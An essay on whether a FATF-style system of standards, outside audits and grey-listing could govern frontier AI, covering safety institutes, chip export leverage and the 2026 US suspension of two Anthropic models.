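1. The club can agree on a text.
2. Outsiders can audit whether a government follows it.
3. A universal body may lawfully use it.
4. States outside the club will accept it.
5. Members of the club will submit to it themselves.
6. A poor result costs a government something.

FATF's record supports all six for money laundering, although critics doubt that it is strict enough with its largest members. Frontier AI differs from money laundering on nearly every point.

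### Agreeing on a text

In 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI. Technical officials have gone into more detail. Government bodies that test advanced models, usually called AI safety institutes, belong to a network now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on automated tests, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). China was not among the network's founders.

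What a club can agree on depends on its members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups, using ratings based on its own judgments. The first group is the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
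| Seoul signatories, including the United States | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries | Low | High | Low | Methods for understanding how models work |

On this view, a club that included both the United States and China could agree on the sample standard's incident reports more easily than on its other requirements. The American government has already agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Although it rejects global governance of AI, it could accept a short text among a few governments while still refusing a world authority.

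FATF also started small. Its founders gave it one year to find common practices against drug money, and it took on terrorist financing only later. A text on incident reports seems achievable within a few years, but one requiring every government to have the power to stop a release does not, at least under the present American administration.

### Auditing from outside

Outsiders can already do some of the assessment without anyone's permission. For the World Internet Conference report, a mostly Chinese team assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information with a cut-off date of August 31, 2026. Sixteen of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only five for controlling how models are deployed. The team warned readers not to treat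 the results as a judgment or ranking of any country.

It is hard to tell from public information whether a government's tests are any good. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American auditing systems, for products and services from aircraft to medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. All four conditions apply to tests for dangerous AI capabilities. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most critical tests, with extensive access to models. This could take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States, by their rough first estimate.

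No world body will have hundreds of model testers soon. But one could manage with far fewer, because it would be auditing the national authority and could ask another country's safety institute to repeat a small sample of the authority's tests. The developer state might refuse to let a foreign institute test the model. The world body would then have to count the refusal against the state, because otherwise every government with a weak authority would refuse.

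FATF's current evaluations suggest that auditors can tell good practice from good laws. Singapore has a strong legal framework but did not get the top grade on any of the 11 practical outcomes, while Latvia got it on five, according to RUSI's *Opening the Door* (2026).

### Legal authority

FATF has no founding treaty and cannot require another organisation to use its rules. The IMF applies them because its own Board decided to, and the Security Council, in resolution 1617, only urged countries to follow them. A world body could take up AI rules written by a few powers in the same way, if its members decided to.

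The IMF's treaty would probably rule out most of the sample standard, but a forum based on consent would largely avoid this problem. States that joined would agree to be assessed, as they do for tax and aviation, and nobody would have to reinterpret an old treaty to cover AI. The forum would have no authority over states that stayed out, but it could publish what it learned about them from public sources. The law is therefore probably the smallest of the six obstacles.

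### Where the developers and data centres are

The few AI powers have reason to put their rules through a world body only if they need the rest of the world, and they may not, because frontier AI is concentrated in so few places. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI in a letter to parliament, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 80 percent and Europe's at about 5 percent, which leaves around 15 percent for everyone else, including China. The estimates date from June 2025, and Aerdts knew of no newer source that confirmed them.

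The developers are at least as concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their closest foreign rivals are mostly Chinese. Aerdts wrote that no European model matched Anthropic's best.

The United States, China and the EU could therefore cover nearly all frontier development today without a world body. This supports starting with a small group, but is a weaker argument for keeping it small in the long term. The United Arab Emirates and India are building large data centres, and a company can move model weights to a new country much faster than that country can set up an inspectorate. Openly published models are also close behind the best closed ones, according to Aerdts, and anyone with enough hardware can run them anywhere. A group that excluded user states would also miss many of the incidents in those states' hospitals and banks.

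Audits for these risks can vary by state. A few dozen states with developers or large data centres need regular visits. Most others would need only a short review of their laws and contact points, with a full audit if a large data centre opened there.

### Judged by other people's rules

Many governments would be assessed against a standard they did not help write, for a technology they did not build. African critics already make a similar complaint about FATF. Afronomicslaw, a forum on international economic law, points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan are among the main suppliers of financial secrecy and that FATF has never listed any of them. Secrecy outside Africa helps people move money illegally out of African countries, some of which FATF has listed.

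Grey-listing also costs some countries more than others. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of capital that followed it was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. A similar list for AI could hurt a country with one new data centre much more than a country with a hundred.

FATF has tried several remedies:

- **Seats.** Jamaica and Nigeria attend its meetings under their own flags as guests from their regional bodies. In June 2026 the chairs of all the regional bodies also began to meet in a new group that advises FATF.
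- **Leadership.** FATF's members chose an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as vice-president from July 2026.
- **Content.** They changed the recommendation on terrorism sanctions in June 2026 so that it does not block humanitarian aid.
- **Openness.** Britain has invited researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence for its own next evaluation, which RUSI calls a first.

None of these gives Jamaica or Nigeria a vote on a rule or a listing. The OECD's tax Forum is more inclusive, giving every member an equal say over reports.

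An AI forum could adopt the tax Forum's approach from the start. The club would write the core requirements, and every state that accepted assessment would have a vote on the audit questions and the final ratings. Club members might fear that the majority would weaken the questions, but they could limit that risk by fixing the core text in advance and changing it only with the consent of both groups.

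States outside the club would also want something in return. FATF's rules mostly gave poorer countries new duties, but an AI standard could give a state test results for the models its hospitals rely on and a right to answers when something goes wrong. Most governments would probably accept this, particularly if refusing made it harder to buy chips. But China's World AI Cooperation Organization gives them an alternative that requires much less of them, and they would use it if China was not in the club.

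### Whether the club would submit

FATF evaluates its own members. It adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and IMF staff led its evaluation of Austria. It has also grey-listed members, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. British officials will hold FATF's presidency when its evaluators visit London in June 2027.

The largest economies have faced less pressure from FATF. It gave the United States its lowest grade in 2016 for rules on who really owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. RUSI says Britain got the best results of any country in 2018 while remaining attractive to people with illicit money, and argues that this damaged FATF's credibility. RUSI has an interest in a more open process because it runs a group of experts preparing evidence for the next British evaluation.

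Losing a member matters less to FATF than it would to a similar body for AI. FATF suspended Russia in 2023 and continued its work. A frontier AI standard without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers and around four-fifths of the computing power. The American government could therefore insist on a lenient assessment in exchange for staying.

The main reason to hope that the United States and China would submit to assessment by a world body is that each wants to know what the other's developers are doing. An American official who thinks China hides dangerous models might accept foreign auditors at home if China had to accept them too. But the two governments could get much of the same information by inspecting each other directly, without involving countries such as Kenya or Peru.

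Both have so far opposed foreign examiners, though they might change their minds after a serious accident. For now, this premise is the most likely to fail.

### What a poor result would cost

Banks act on FATF's lists partly because their own supervisors can punish them for handling criminal money. A company that sells chips or access to models faces no such penalty for dealing with a country that oversees AI badly. Governments would have to create one, for example by refusing export licences.

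The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can cut off access to models. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

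The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor, known software flaws. Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the government dropped the restrictions on June 30 after a Commerce Department review. Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

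Foreign users lost the models within hours, faster than any chip embargo works, and had no right of appeal. The Dutch government had no warning. But Aerdts judged that losing a single model would do little harm to Dutch competitiveness, because enough good alternatives remained. Cutting off every American model would be far more serious and would also cost American companies a large part of their revenue.

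The Dutch government responded by calling for stronger European AI and for cooperation with other countries to secure access. Each use of this weapon gives foreign governments another reason to reduce their dependence, so a club could probably use it only a few times before it became much less effective.

Chip restrictions work more slowly. A data centre keeps running after its supplier stops selling to it, but it can't expand, and within a few years its equipment falls behind. Only a few countries design or manufacture the most advanced chips or make the machines that produce them, so a small group could restrict supply. Smugglers would get round some of the restrictions, and China is developing its own chips.

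A developer state could lose only access to foreign markets. The EU could restrict that access but would risk American tariffs by doing so. A poor result could therefore be very expensive for a state that wants to build data centres, but it would cost the United States or China little.

### A division of labour

No single organisation could do all of this, but the work could be split among three groups.

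AI safety institutes would supply the tests. Their network would write common methods, train national authorities and repeat a sample of tests when an auditor asked. The institutes should not grade governments, because most institutes belong to the governments that would write the standard.

A universal body would audit governments. Its teams would visit national authorities, read case files, inspect some data centres and draft the ratings. Its members would then approve the ratings, and no single state could veto them. The body would not need the power to punish anyone, which should make it easier for states to join.

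States that control chips, models or large markets would impose the consequences. They should announce in advance what each rating would lead to, so that governments know what they stand to lose. A poor rating might first bring extra conditions on new chip exports, and only later a ban. The consequences should end once a country fixes its failings. FATF has had trouble with this, since countries that leave the grey list recover only part of the capital they lost.

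This arrangement would resemble FATF's, with two differences. First, the AI powers would write the rules but give up control of the ratings, whereas FATF's members write the rules, evaluate one another and decide on the lists. Second, export officials would have to make a decision each time, whereas banks act on FATF's lists mostly on their own.

### The three sample states under this arrangement

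The data-centre state's security rules are still a draft, so the universal body would put it on a public list with an action plan. Chip-exporting states would withhold licences for new large data centres but leave existing ones alone. The state's parliament would probably pass the rules quickly. Before the state came off the list, a second team would visit to confirm that inspections had begun. The arrangement would work best in this case because the state wants something the club controls.

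The network of institutes could send the user state's officials the results of tests abroad, which they can't check themselves. If foreign developers had ignored the user state's letters about incidents, the auditors would pass copies to the team examining the developer state and would not lower the user state's rating. Cutting the user state off from models would be pointless, since it would mainly hurt patients and bank customers.

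In the developer state, the auditors would ask an institute from another country to repeat two of the developer's safety tests. Suppose the institute found that the model could break into well-protected networks, and the original testers had missed this. The state would deserve a poor rating, and foreign customers could demand new tests before buying the next model.

### Where it breaks

The developer state may also be the main supplier of chips and models. It would then be responsible for punishing itself, which it would not do. The other members could pressure it only by restricting access to their markets, and many of their companies would be unhappy to lose the best models. The arrangement could therefore be strict with states that host data centres and lenient with those that produce the most dangerous models.

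Open models are another gap, because a state with a poor rating can keep using them. The club could still restrict the chips needed to run them at scale.

The few safety institutes that can judge a frontier model could become a bottleneck. If one of them criticised its own country's leading company, the company might stop cooperating. An auditor would have little choice but to use institutes from countries that compete with the developer state or depend on it.

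FATF gives countries three years to make their most important reforms. That would be too long for frontier AI, so an AI forum would need an emergency procedure for urgent failings.

The cut-off in June points to another weakness. The American order applied equally to all other countries, regardless of how well they oversaw AI. A government will not pay for inspectors and admit foreign auditors to keep its access to models if the supplier may cut it off anyway. The United States would have to promise to keep supplying models to countries that earn good ratings, and after June those countries would want the promise in writing.
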